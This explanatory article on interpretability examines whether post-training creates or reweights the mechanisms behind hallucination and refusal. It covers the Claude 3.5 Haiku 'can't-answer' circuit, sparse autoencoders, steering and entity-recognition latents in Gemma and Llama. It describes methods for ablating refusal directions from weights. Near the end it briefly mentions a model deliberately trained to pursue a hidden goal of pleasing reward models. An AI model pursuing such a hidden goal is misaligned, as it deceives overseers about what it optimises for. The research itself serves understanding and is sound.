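# How post-training changes the mechanisms behind hallucination and refusal in language models

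## What would count as creating a mechanism, and what as reweighting one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they train the base model further to answer as an assistant, which produces a chat model.

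When a question has no answer in its training data, a base model usually hallucinates, continuing with something fluent, specific and false. A chat model often replies that it does not have the information. Chat models also decline many requests that their developers regard as harmful. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, try to establish what changed to produce these refusals. Post-training may have created new mechanisms, connected existing ones to a new output, or only made existing ones stronger or weaker.

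### Why a base model guesses

In the training text, a sentence that begins with a person's name and goes on to mention the sport that person plays nearly always ends with a sport. Some sport is therefore the best prediction even for a name that never occurred in the data. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku named a sport for an unknown man when it was run without chat formatting.

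Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower bound on such errors. They sort plausible strings into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and pose a classification task in which half the strings come from valid training text and half are random errors. Any base model can double as a classifier for this task: it accepts every string to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

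$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. Take birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is small, and no pattern helps with a birthday that the data never mention, so the classifier does little better than chance. For arbitrary facts of this sort, the hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The bound holds even when the training text contains no mistakes.

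As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors, but it would predict its pretraining text poorly, because that isn't how the text continues. So a wrong guess is weak evidence about what happens inside the model. Pretraining could produce an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, since such a signal would help predict text, without training the model to refuse in response to it.

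### What post-training adds

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict the assistant's side of example dialogues. Preference optimisation often follows. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates responses, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, describe current practice as a "massive post-training phase" of SFT and RL.

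Some developers deliberately train models to admit ignorance. Google's technical report on Gemma 2, quoted in *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), states that data encouraging refusals improved the models' factuality scores. But Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, more than abstaining. Developers who optimise for such benchmarks will tend to preserve guessing.

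Many RL methods also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. With reward $r$, penalty strength $\beta$ and starting model $\pi_0$, the best achievable model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. *Neural Thickets* (2026) notes that such training can therefore be interpreted as a reweighting of the pretrained distribution. This interpretation describes the model's outputs. A refusal that the starting model produced once in ten thousand attempts may become the usual response, but the formula doesn't show which internal components had to change for that to happen.

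### Two kinds of refusal

Ferrando and colleagues define knowledge refusal as declining to answer for lack of information or database access, rather than for safety reasons. Declining for safety reasons is harm refusal. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, although it will write one for either product alone.

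In that model, both kinds of refusal tend to open with "I apologize", so counting refusals by their opening phrase would lump them together. Their triggers differ, however. A knowledge refusal occurs when the model lacks facts about the person or topic in the question, while a harm refusal occurs when it detects a danger, sometimes by inference. Their origins may differ too, and evidence about one does not apply to the other without a separate test.

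### What there is to find inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ performs two additions:

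$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The formula leaves out a normalisation step. $\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for the layer's attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and $\mathrm{MLP}$ stands for a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. When a prompt asks about a person, for example, early heads gather the parts of the name at the name's last token, and later heads move the requested fact from there to the position where the answer begins. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token. Because every component only adds to the stream, a researcher can change one contribution and see how the output changes.

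Most individual neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for features, which they usually treat as directions in the residual stream. On this view, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, and the projection of $h$ onto $\phi_i$ shows how strongly feature $i$ is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. The simplest way to find a direction is to average the residual stream over prompts that lead to one behaviour, such as refusal, and subtract the average over prompts that lead to the other.

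That method requires the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $x$ in terms of a large learned dictionary. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues used,

$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = a(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $a(x)$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The JumpReLU function sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$. Training minimises

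$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0$$

The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction, $\lVert a(x)\rVert_0$ counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Minimising this loss tends to produce dictionary directions that people can interpret. A crosscoder applies the same idea to two models at once.

Once researchers have a direction $d$, they can test what it does by steering. Adding it to the activations, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$, shows whether more of the feature produces more of the behaviour, and removing it shows whether the behaviour depends on the feature. To remove the direction permanently, they can edit every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, $W \leftarrow W - W d^{\top} d$, so that no component can write along $d$. A probe is a more modest tool, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input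 from the model's activations.

A circuit is a set of components or features together with the connections through which they jointly produce a behaviour. The distinction between a feature and its connections matters here because post-training can change either without changing the other.

### Three hypotheses

Reweighting is the most conservative account. The base model already has the feature and a connection from it to refusal, and post-training changes only a strength or a threshold. There are precedents for other abilities. According to the literature review in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities in a text.

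Under repurposing, the feature exists in the base model but has a different function. For example, a signal for unfamiliar names might help a base model predict that a descriptive phrase will follow, such as "a retired dentist from Ohio" in a newspaper article. Post-training would then connect that signal to refusal.

Creation means that post-training forms a feature with no counterpart in the base model. A plausible example is a detector for "the user is asking the assistant for something it must decline", since ordinary text contains few assistants. In theory, creation should be rare, because in the simplified mathematical model of *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), a feature whose strength is exactly zero when post-training begins stays at zero throughout. A real network probably has few exact zeros after pretraining, so the result is more a reason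 to expect easy reuse than a proof that nothing new can form.

A change in behaviour is consistent with all three accounts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues similarly about capabilities in general that an improvement after SFT or RL does not by itself show whether the training created an ability or drew out one the base model could already reach.

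The borders between the hypotheses are less sharp than the names suggest. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, approximate the probability of a behaviour $b$ on input $x$ as

$$p(b\mid x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\beta^{\top}\,[\,z(x) + \tau\,]\right), \qquad z(x) = U^{\top}\phi(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the model's internal state, $U$ is a small set of directions relevant to the behaviour, and $z(x)$ is the input's position along them. The gain vector $\beta$ sets how strongly that position affects the output, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues call a change reweighting if $U$ stays fixed while the usual values of $z$, $\beta$ or $\tau$ change, and rewriting if $U$ itself changes.

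In these terms, repurposing means that $\beta$ is close to zero in the base model and substantial in the chat model. It is one end of a scale that also includes reweighting, and whether a very weak connection counts as no connection depends on how sensitive the experiment is. Rewriting covers more than creation, because an old feature may have rotated to a new direction.

Wang and colleagues followed models through training and found that SFT changed $U$ substantially, while reward-based training mostly preserved it. They studied repetition loops and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), not refusal, but their result is a reason to ask at which stage of training a model learned a given refusal.

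The hypotheses lead to different expectations about a comparison between a base model and the chat model made from it:

| Hypothesis | Is the feature in the base model? | Does it affect refusal there? | Does a direction from one model work in the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes, though perhaps weakly or seldom | Yes, in both directions, possibly at a different strength |
| Repurposing | Yes | No, it has some other effect | In part: a base-model direction changes refusal in the chat model, while the chat-model direction tracks the same property in the base model but causes no refusals there |
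| Creation | No | No | No: the base model has no matching direction, and the chat model's direction tracks nothing consistent there |

The middle column is hard to fill in because a base model continues text, so it will refuse only if the prompt makes a refusal a likely continuation, as a transcript of a dialogue might. If the model never refuses under the prompts a researcher tries, a zero effect is weak evidence about the feature.

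The transfer column doesn't distinguish reweighting from repurposing, since both predict that a direction from the base model will change refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues obtained this result with SAE directions from base models and took it to suggest repurposing. The result is evidence against post-training having created the feature they steered, but to choose between reweighting and repurposing, we would also need to know how the direction affects refusals in the base model.

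A refusal may also involve several features that formed at different stages of training. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining produces features for many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then combines these into more general "harmful request" features, which trigger the refusal. If so, fine-tuning created the general features but not the specific ones, and it would be wrong to classify the whole refusal mechanism as either created or reweighted.

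### Why no single test decides between them

Suppose that a probe finds a signal for unfamiliar names in a base model. This does not establish that the model uses the signal, because the probe is disconnected from the model, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of unused information in a tiny network that takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. The network has three internal units, which hold $i+j$, $k$ and $i+j+k$, and only the last is connected to the output. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 4 and 9, and the output is 9. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, but the output would still be 9 if that unit were overwritten with any other number.

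This also happens in language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a finding by Konrad and colleagues that a simple probe can read the moral framing of a text from a pretrained model's activations, although this information has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only as a source of hypotheses. Barez and colleagues warn against taking low probe accuracy as proof that a property is absent. A successful probe of the pretrained model makes it less likely that post-training created the information, but it doesn't show whether the chat model's refusals depend on it.

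Steering intervenes in the model, but it can produce an effect that the model would never produce by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen in experiments that copy part of an activation from one run of a model into another. Such an experiment can seem to succeed along a direction that combines two unrelated components. One component differs between the two runs but does not affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but normally does not differ between the runs.

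For example, suppose a network turns its input $x$ into the internal state $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output as twice the middle number plus the last one. The output always equals $x$, and it comes entirely from the last number because the middle one is always 0. If we run the network on 0 and copy in, from a run on 1, only the part of the state along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the state becomes $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ and the output becomes 1, the same as if we had copied the whole state. The copy doesn't change the last number, the only one the network normally relies on, but it makes the direction look like the one that carries $x$.

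Work on refusal mostly intervenes on the residual stream, where researchers have considered this illusion less likely. But *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that even a validated residual-stream direction had a larger effect than copying the entire state. The risk is greater when the direction comes from a different model, because the receiving model may never use it. Adding a direction can show only that the model can be made to refuse, so it is useful to test removing it as well. If ordinary refusals become rarer when no component can write along the direction, the chat model was probably relying on something there.

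A dictionary is limited by the model and data it was trained on. An SAE trained on a base model will describe a chat model's activations using the base model's features. A feature that is new in the chat model has no latent of its own, so it ends up in the reconstruction error or spread over several old latents. Lindsey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. This is consistent with fine-tuning having created such features, but also with the features having already existed and the dictionary's training text hardly ever activating them.

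Training a separate dictionary for each model has the opposite problem, because some latents will seem unique to the chat model by accident. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction of an old feature, and current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one. Barez and colleagues advise treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis until further tests support it.

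Comparing where a mechanism sits in the two models is also not enough to tell whether training created or reweighted it, because a circuit in a new place may still carry out the same computation as before. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the circuits for its test tasks migrated substantially during training.

A stronger design combines several of these tests and fixes its prediction before training starts. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) did this for context grounding, the tendency to follow a supplied document over a memorised answer. It took the direction for grounding from the starting model before any of the compared training methods had run, so the training could not have shaped it. Intervening on the mechanism increased grounding in the starting model, and intervening after training suppressed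 gains from SFT and DPO. We would expect this pattern if training reweighted an existing mechanism. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, though, so we cannot tell from this experiment what pretraining alone had created. Answering that question for refusals would require the same design with a true base model and prompts that it sometimes refuses.

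## How does a chat model decide that it cannot answer?

The most detailed account of how a chat model declines a question it cannot answer comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays, and it apologised that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". They traced the features behind both answers and concluded that the model refuses by default in a conversation, and that recognising a familiar name switches off the refusal.

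### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph shows the steps by which a model produced one particular token. Most of its nodes are features, and each edge shows how much one feature raised or lowered another. SAE features are not enough to build this graph, because an SAE describes the model's state at one point but not how the model computes the next state from it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the companion paper on method, instead uses a transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a sparse dictionary like an SAE's, so it can take the MLP's place.

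In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the predicted MLP output, then

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

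The training loss has the same two parts as an SAE's. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a model that only approximates the original. For an 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues also studied, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore measure the transcoder's errors on it and add them back as fixed "error nodes". The corrected replacement produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the error nodes remain unexplained.

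The transcoder does not replace the attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues record the attention patterns on the prompt, which determine how much each token position takes from every earlier one, and hold them fixed along with the normalisation factors. This makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a fixed weight, and the total input to the target is the sum of its edges:

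$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

If the attention patterns could also change, one feature's effect would depend on the other features, so there would be no unique way to divide the total effect among them.

However, a graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature on option B, but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. The Haiku study came before this extension, so if recognising a name also changes what the heads attend to, its graphs would not show that part of the mechanism.

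A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles, such as the "can't answer" features in Haiku.

### Why the model refuses to name Batkin's sport

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model, "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." They computed the graph for the first token of the model's apology, since that token in effect determines whether the model answers or refuses.

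Two pathways compete at that point. In one, features related to sport activate features that make the name of a sport more likely as the next word. This pathway needs no information about Batkin, and on its own it would produce a guess.

The other pathway runs through the can't-answer features. In other texts, these features are active where an assistant corrects or questions the premise of a request, or says it has too little information to respond. On the Batkin prompt, they make "I apologize" more likely, and their effect outweighs that of the sport features.

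The can't-answer features receive input from two sources. The first is a set of features that are active on almost any text formatted as a conversation between a "Human" and an "Assistant", the format in which Haiku receives its users' messages. Since this input is present whatever the question is, Lindsey and colleagues infer that the can't-answer features are on by default in every conversation. The second source is a group of unknown-name features. The individual tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names both activate these. So the model also seems to treat a name as unfamiliar by default, unless something suppresses the unknown-name features.

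### How a familiar name prevents the refusal

If a chat model refuses by default, something must stop it from refusing questions it can answer. Lindsey and colleagues looked for this mechanism in the Michael Jordan prompt, which differs from the earlier prompt only in the surname.

The search was harder for Jordan than for Batkin, because an attribution graph normally includes only active features. The can't-answer features affect the Jordan answer by being inactive, and the transcoder has millions of other inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about known entities with prompts about unknown ones. The Batkin prompt showed which features to look for, so the researchers could add them to the Jordan graph and trace what was suppressing them.

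All of the can't-answer features were inactive or weaker on the Jordan prompt. Two groups of features inhibit them: known-entity features, which respond to familiar names, and known-answer features, which respond to questions the model can answer. Features specific to Michael Jordan activate both groups. Other Jordan features make "basketball" in particular more likely, and the general pathway for naming a sport also contributes to the answer.

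Suppose, using invented numbers, that a can't-answer feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 2. The conversation format contributes 3, an unfamiliar name contributes 1, and the known-entity and known-answer features together subtract 6 when the name is as familiar as Jordan's. For Batkin the total is $3 + 1 = 4$, so the feature is active and the model refuses. For Jordan it is $3 - 6 = -3$, so the feature is inactive and the model answers. The real circuit involves many features and error terms, but Lindsey and colleagues propose that it combines inputs in this way.

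### What happened when researchers changed the features

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test the hypothesis, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activations of groups of features in Haiku. They computed the MLP outputs that the change would produce up to a chosen layer, held those outputs fixed, and ran the rest of the model.

Part of the result of such an experiment is guaranteed in advance. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is "nearly forced" to agree with the graph, because both come from the same weights. So if researchers activate the known-answer features and the can't-answer features weaken, that is weak evidence for the proposed circuit. Changes in what the model writes are stronger evidence, because the altered signal must pass through later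 layers that the researchers did not control.

Activating the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin prompt stopped the refusal, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. The intervention supplied no facts about Batkin, so we would expect this result if the can't-answer features had been suppressing a guess that the model would otherwise have made.

The reverse intervention had a weaker effect. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt, the model only sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", and it did not give the full apology that Batkin's name produced. The prompt had demanded a one-word answer, so these replies may be the nearest thing to a refusal that the instruction allows.

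Unexpectedly, activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model refuse. The reason may be that recognition overrides unfamiliarity when both signals are present. In the invented sum, adding 1 for an unfamiliar name raises Jordan's total only from −3 to −2, because the recognition features are still active and subtract 6. Another possibility is that the unknown-name features have little influence of their own and refusal depends mostly on the conversation format. Inhibiting the recognition features while activating the unknown-name features, in varying proportions, would help to separate these explanations.

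### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

The circuit may explain why a chat model that can refuse still hallucinates. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of their co-authors, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

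The Batson refusal works much like the Batkin one. Features for the assistant's role and two features that seem to represent unknown names activate the can't-answer features, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt is active. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated those known-answer features, the unknown-name and can't-answer features weakened, and the model invented a paper. Stronger activation had a larger effect.

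On the Karpathy prompt, several of the same features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the can't-answer features. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially suppressed these known-answer and known-entity features, the can't-answer features grew stronger and the model eventually refused. In the invented sum, if Karpathy's name subtracts 2, the total is $3 - 2 = 1$, which is too low for a refusal. Removing that inhibition and letting the unknown-name features become active raises the total to 4.

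The false citation seems to result from the circuit responding to a familiar name when the question requires a specific fact. The model recognised Karpathy's name, which is a reasonable sign that it knows something about him, but it had no reliable memory of the paper title the question asked for. With the refusal suppressed, it produced the most plausible title for a deep learning researcher. This explains why a hallucination about a familiar person can be more specific and convincing than a guess about a stranger.

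If this account is right, a model should hallucinate most readily about people it recognises but about whom it lacks the requested fact. It should also refuse to answer about people it does know if their names activate the recognition features too weakly. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports signs of this second error in Google's Gemma-4-12B, which refused to answer about seven of 42 well-known athletes when asked in Polish. When each refused athlete was paired with each answered one, the refused athlete had the lower familiarity score in about 95% of pairs. The score was taken from the model's activations before it began to answer. This result fits the account, but with only seven refusals it is suggestive at best.

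Brzezinka also reports an earlier result on Bielik, a family of Polish models. Measures of internal activity separated well-known from fabricated names almost perfectly, but were much worse at predicting whether the model's answer would be correct. Familiarity is therefore different from knowledge of a given fact, and a refusal circuit that responds mainly to familiarity will make errors when the model has one without the other.

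Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about how much the Haiku circuit detects beyond familiarity. The known-answer features they found appear quite general and respond to more than names, so the model may have some way of estimating whether it can answer a question. They leave open whether the model is aware of what it knows or is making a plausible guess based on who the question is about. The Karpathy example is a single case that supports the second explanation.

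### How strong the evidence is

Lindsey and colleagues found attribution graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published case studies come from those successes. They describe the case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. The hallucination study uses four prompts about named people, so it cannot show how often Haiku's refusals work this way or what share of its hallucinations comes from misfiring recognition.

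A more serious concern is the size of the interventions. They had to be large compared with the features' natural activations to produce interesting effects, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had captured only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues describe the choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. They often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original value to change the output, because setting it to zero did too little. When they added a feature that had not been active on a prompt, they often made it much stronger than it normally gets.

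Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features play the roles the graph assigns to them but share those roles with other parts of the model, so the experiment has to overcompensate. If so, the circuit is real but incomplete. Alternatively, a very large change may push the model into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text, where it stops refusing for unrelated reasons. The gradual effect on the Batson prompt is evidence against such general disruption, as is the sensible content of the answers. Even chess, though a strange choice of sport, answers the question. A useful control is to change unrelated features by the same amount and check whether the model still refuses.

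The labels are also uncertain. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when labelling features for adding two numbers, even though they could check those features against every possible sum. They once labelled a feature as representing sums ending in 5 when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A feature such as "unknown name" can't be checked against a complete list of cases, and they think such broad labels probably conflate several roles.

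Finally, a replacement model can match the original's output on a prompt but compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in the 18-layer research model by changing features and comparing how the two models responded. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and the similarity declined in later layers. Because the refusal circuit involves several successive steps, its individual connections are less certain than its overall effect on the output.

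### Have other researchers reproduced it?

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Haiku because its weights are not public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote a joint review with researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and Decode. They report that several groups have since reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates features for Texas before features for Austin, as it does in Haiku.

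The review does not include the can't-answer circuit among the reproduced examples it describes. One likely reason is that the models in the main public library have at most 4 billion parameters, and the review notes that the mechanisms in such small models are often less interesting than those in Haiku. Larger models take a lot of compute to study. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The circuit is also hard to study with this method because its central step is one group of features suppressing another, and the review lists identifying important suppressive connections as an open problem.

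Researchers have had more success testing what the circuit does without mapping its parts. Brzezinka added a single familiarity direction to the residual stream of Gemma-4-12B at one layer, varying its strength and sign. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised the refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering towards familiarity lowered the rate on unknown names from 73% to zero. This is evidence from another developer's model for the central causal claim about Haiku, that making a name seem familiar to the model prevents refusal and making it seem unfamiliar causes it.

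The effect on well-known names looks stronger than in Haiku, where activating the unknown-name features did not produce a refusal for Jordan. But the two experiments are not equivalent, because moving an activation along one familiarity direction can weaken the recognition signal and strengthen the unfamiliarity signal at the same time, while Lindsey and colleagues changed only one of the two groups of features.

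Brzezinka's results also hint that detection and refusal happen in separate steps. Among obscure and fabricated names, the middle-layer familiarity score did not predict which ones Gemma would refuse, but late-layer activations did. We would expect this if recognition fed into a later refusal stage that also had other inputs, as seems to happen in Haiku.

A model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still fabricate an answer, because the connection between detection and refusal can be missing or even reversed. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in the model's internal state that separated fake entities from real ones perfectly but lowered the probability of tokens that begin a refusal. For the question "Capital of Norlandia?", the model's intermediate state already favoured "Nor", the start of the invented name, with a probability of about 99%. The part of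 the state unrelated to detection, much of it involved in copying the name, was typically about twelve times as large as the detection signal.

Haiku's default may not be typical either. Of Brzezinka's twelve chat models, only Gemma-4-12B refused without special prompting. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes ten open models in which a tendency to answer builds up first, and later signals to abstain often fail to overturn it.

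### What the circuit shows about post-training

Without chat formatting, Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", about an unknown man, with "pickleball". Both this prompt and the chat-formatted one were given to the finished chat model, so this is not a comparison of a model before and after post-training, although Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as "operating as a base model" without the formatting. The prompts also differed in more than format, since the first was a text to complete and the other was a question to answer.

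The pickleball completion could occur even if the refusal circuit were complete. In the invented sum, removing the conversation format removes its contribution of 3. Batkin's unfamiliar name still adds 1, but the threshold is 2, so the can't-answer feature stays inactive and the model guesses, even though every connection that post-training may have built is still there. The completion shows that Haiku's refusals depend on the prompt, but not which parts of the circuit its base model contained.

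The transcoder doesn't show when the circuit's features formed either, because Ameisen and colleagues trained it on the finished model's activations, using a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data. Some indirect evidence exists about the separate parts of the circuit, and it does not point to a single origin.

The pathways that produce an answer probably form without post-training. The 18-layer research model, which had only been pretrained, completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Its attribution graph has the same two routes as Haiku's, one from the word "sport" to sports in general and one from Jordan's name to basketball. This model is not Haiku's base model, but it shows that pretraining can produce the answer-producing half of the mechanism. The case study used only a famous name, so it doesn't show whether the model also had features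 for unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments with base-model SAEs on Gemma address that question more directly.

The connection between the conversation format and the can't-answer features more likely comes from post-training, because fine-tuning data consist largely of conversations in this format. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar connection in another model, which they had deliberately trained to please reward models, the systems that score responses during reinforcement learning. Features representing the biases of reward models were active in every conversation and received direct input from features for the conversation format. The researchers think fine-tuning most likely created this link. The can't-answer connection could plausibly have formed the same way, although training a model to pursue a hidden goal is unusual and may not work like teaching it to admit ignorance.

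The origin of the can't-answer features is the hardest to determine. They typically activate in contexts involving an assistant, which suggests that they formed during post-training. But ordinary web text also includes interviews, forums and customer-service transcripts in which people decline to answer questions. A base model could have learned a feature for "the speaker lacks the information" from such text, and post-training could have applied it to the assistant.

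Each of the three hypotheses from the previous section corresponds to a different change in the sum. Under reweighting, the base model already had the can't-answer feature, and the conversation format gave it an input of, say, 1. Batkin's total would then be $1 + 1 = 2$, which does not exceed the threshold, so the model would guess. Post-training would only have had to raise the format's input to 3. Under repurposing, the feature existed but served another purpose, such as predicting evasive replies in interviews, and the format contributed nothing to it. Under creation, the base model had no such feature.

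To distinguish these cases, researchers with access to Haiku's base model could give it the Batkin question in the conversation format. They could then check whether the can't-answer direction is active, what feeds into it, and whether strengthening it makes the model more likely to say it doesn't know. They would also need a dictionary that covers both models, such as a crosscoder.

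## Could the base model already tell known entities from unknown ones?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals depend partly on whether it recognises a name. Its base model is not public, so researchers have looked for the origin of this recognition in open models. Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 (2B and 9B parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B). They found latents in the base models that respond mostly to entities the model knows, and others that respond mostly to entities it doesn't know. Steering with these latents changed how often the chat models refused, so they concluded that post-training had repurposed an existing mechanism. There is good evidence that the base models recognise entities, but the evidence for repurposing is weaker because nobody seems to have tested whether the latents affect refusals in a base model.

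### Deciding what a model knows

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each entity had several attributes, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a song's artist, album, year and genre. They turned these attributes into unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and compared the model's completions with the database, allowing for small differences in spelling.

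An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Entities with exactly one correct attribute were discarded. Because the labels depend on each model's answers, a song labelled unknown for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma may be labelled known for the larger one.

They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess an attribute correctly, or know an entity but not the facts they asked about. Random mistakes would make the two groups more alike and a detector harder to find. Systematic mistakes would be a bigger problem. For example, if a city's name reveals its country, the "known" label partly reflects how informative the name is. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) studies single facts rather than entities, applying probes and SAEs to combinations of an entity, a relation and an attribute.

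### Finding the latents

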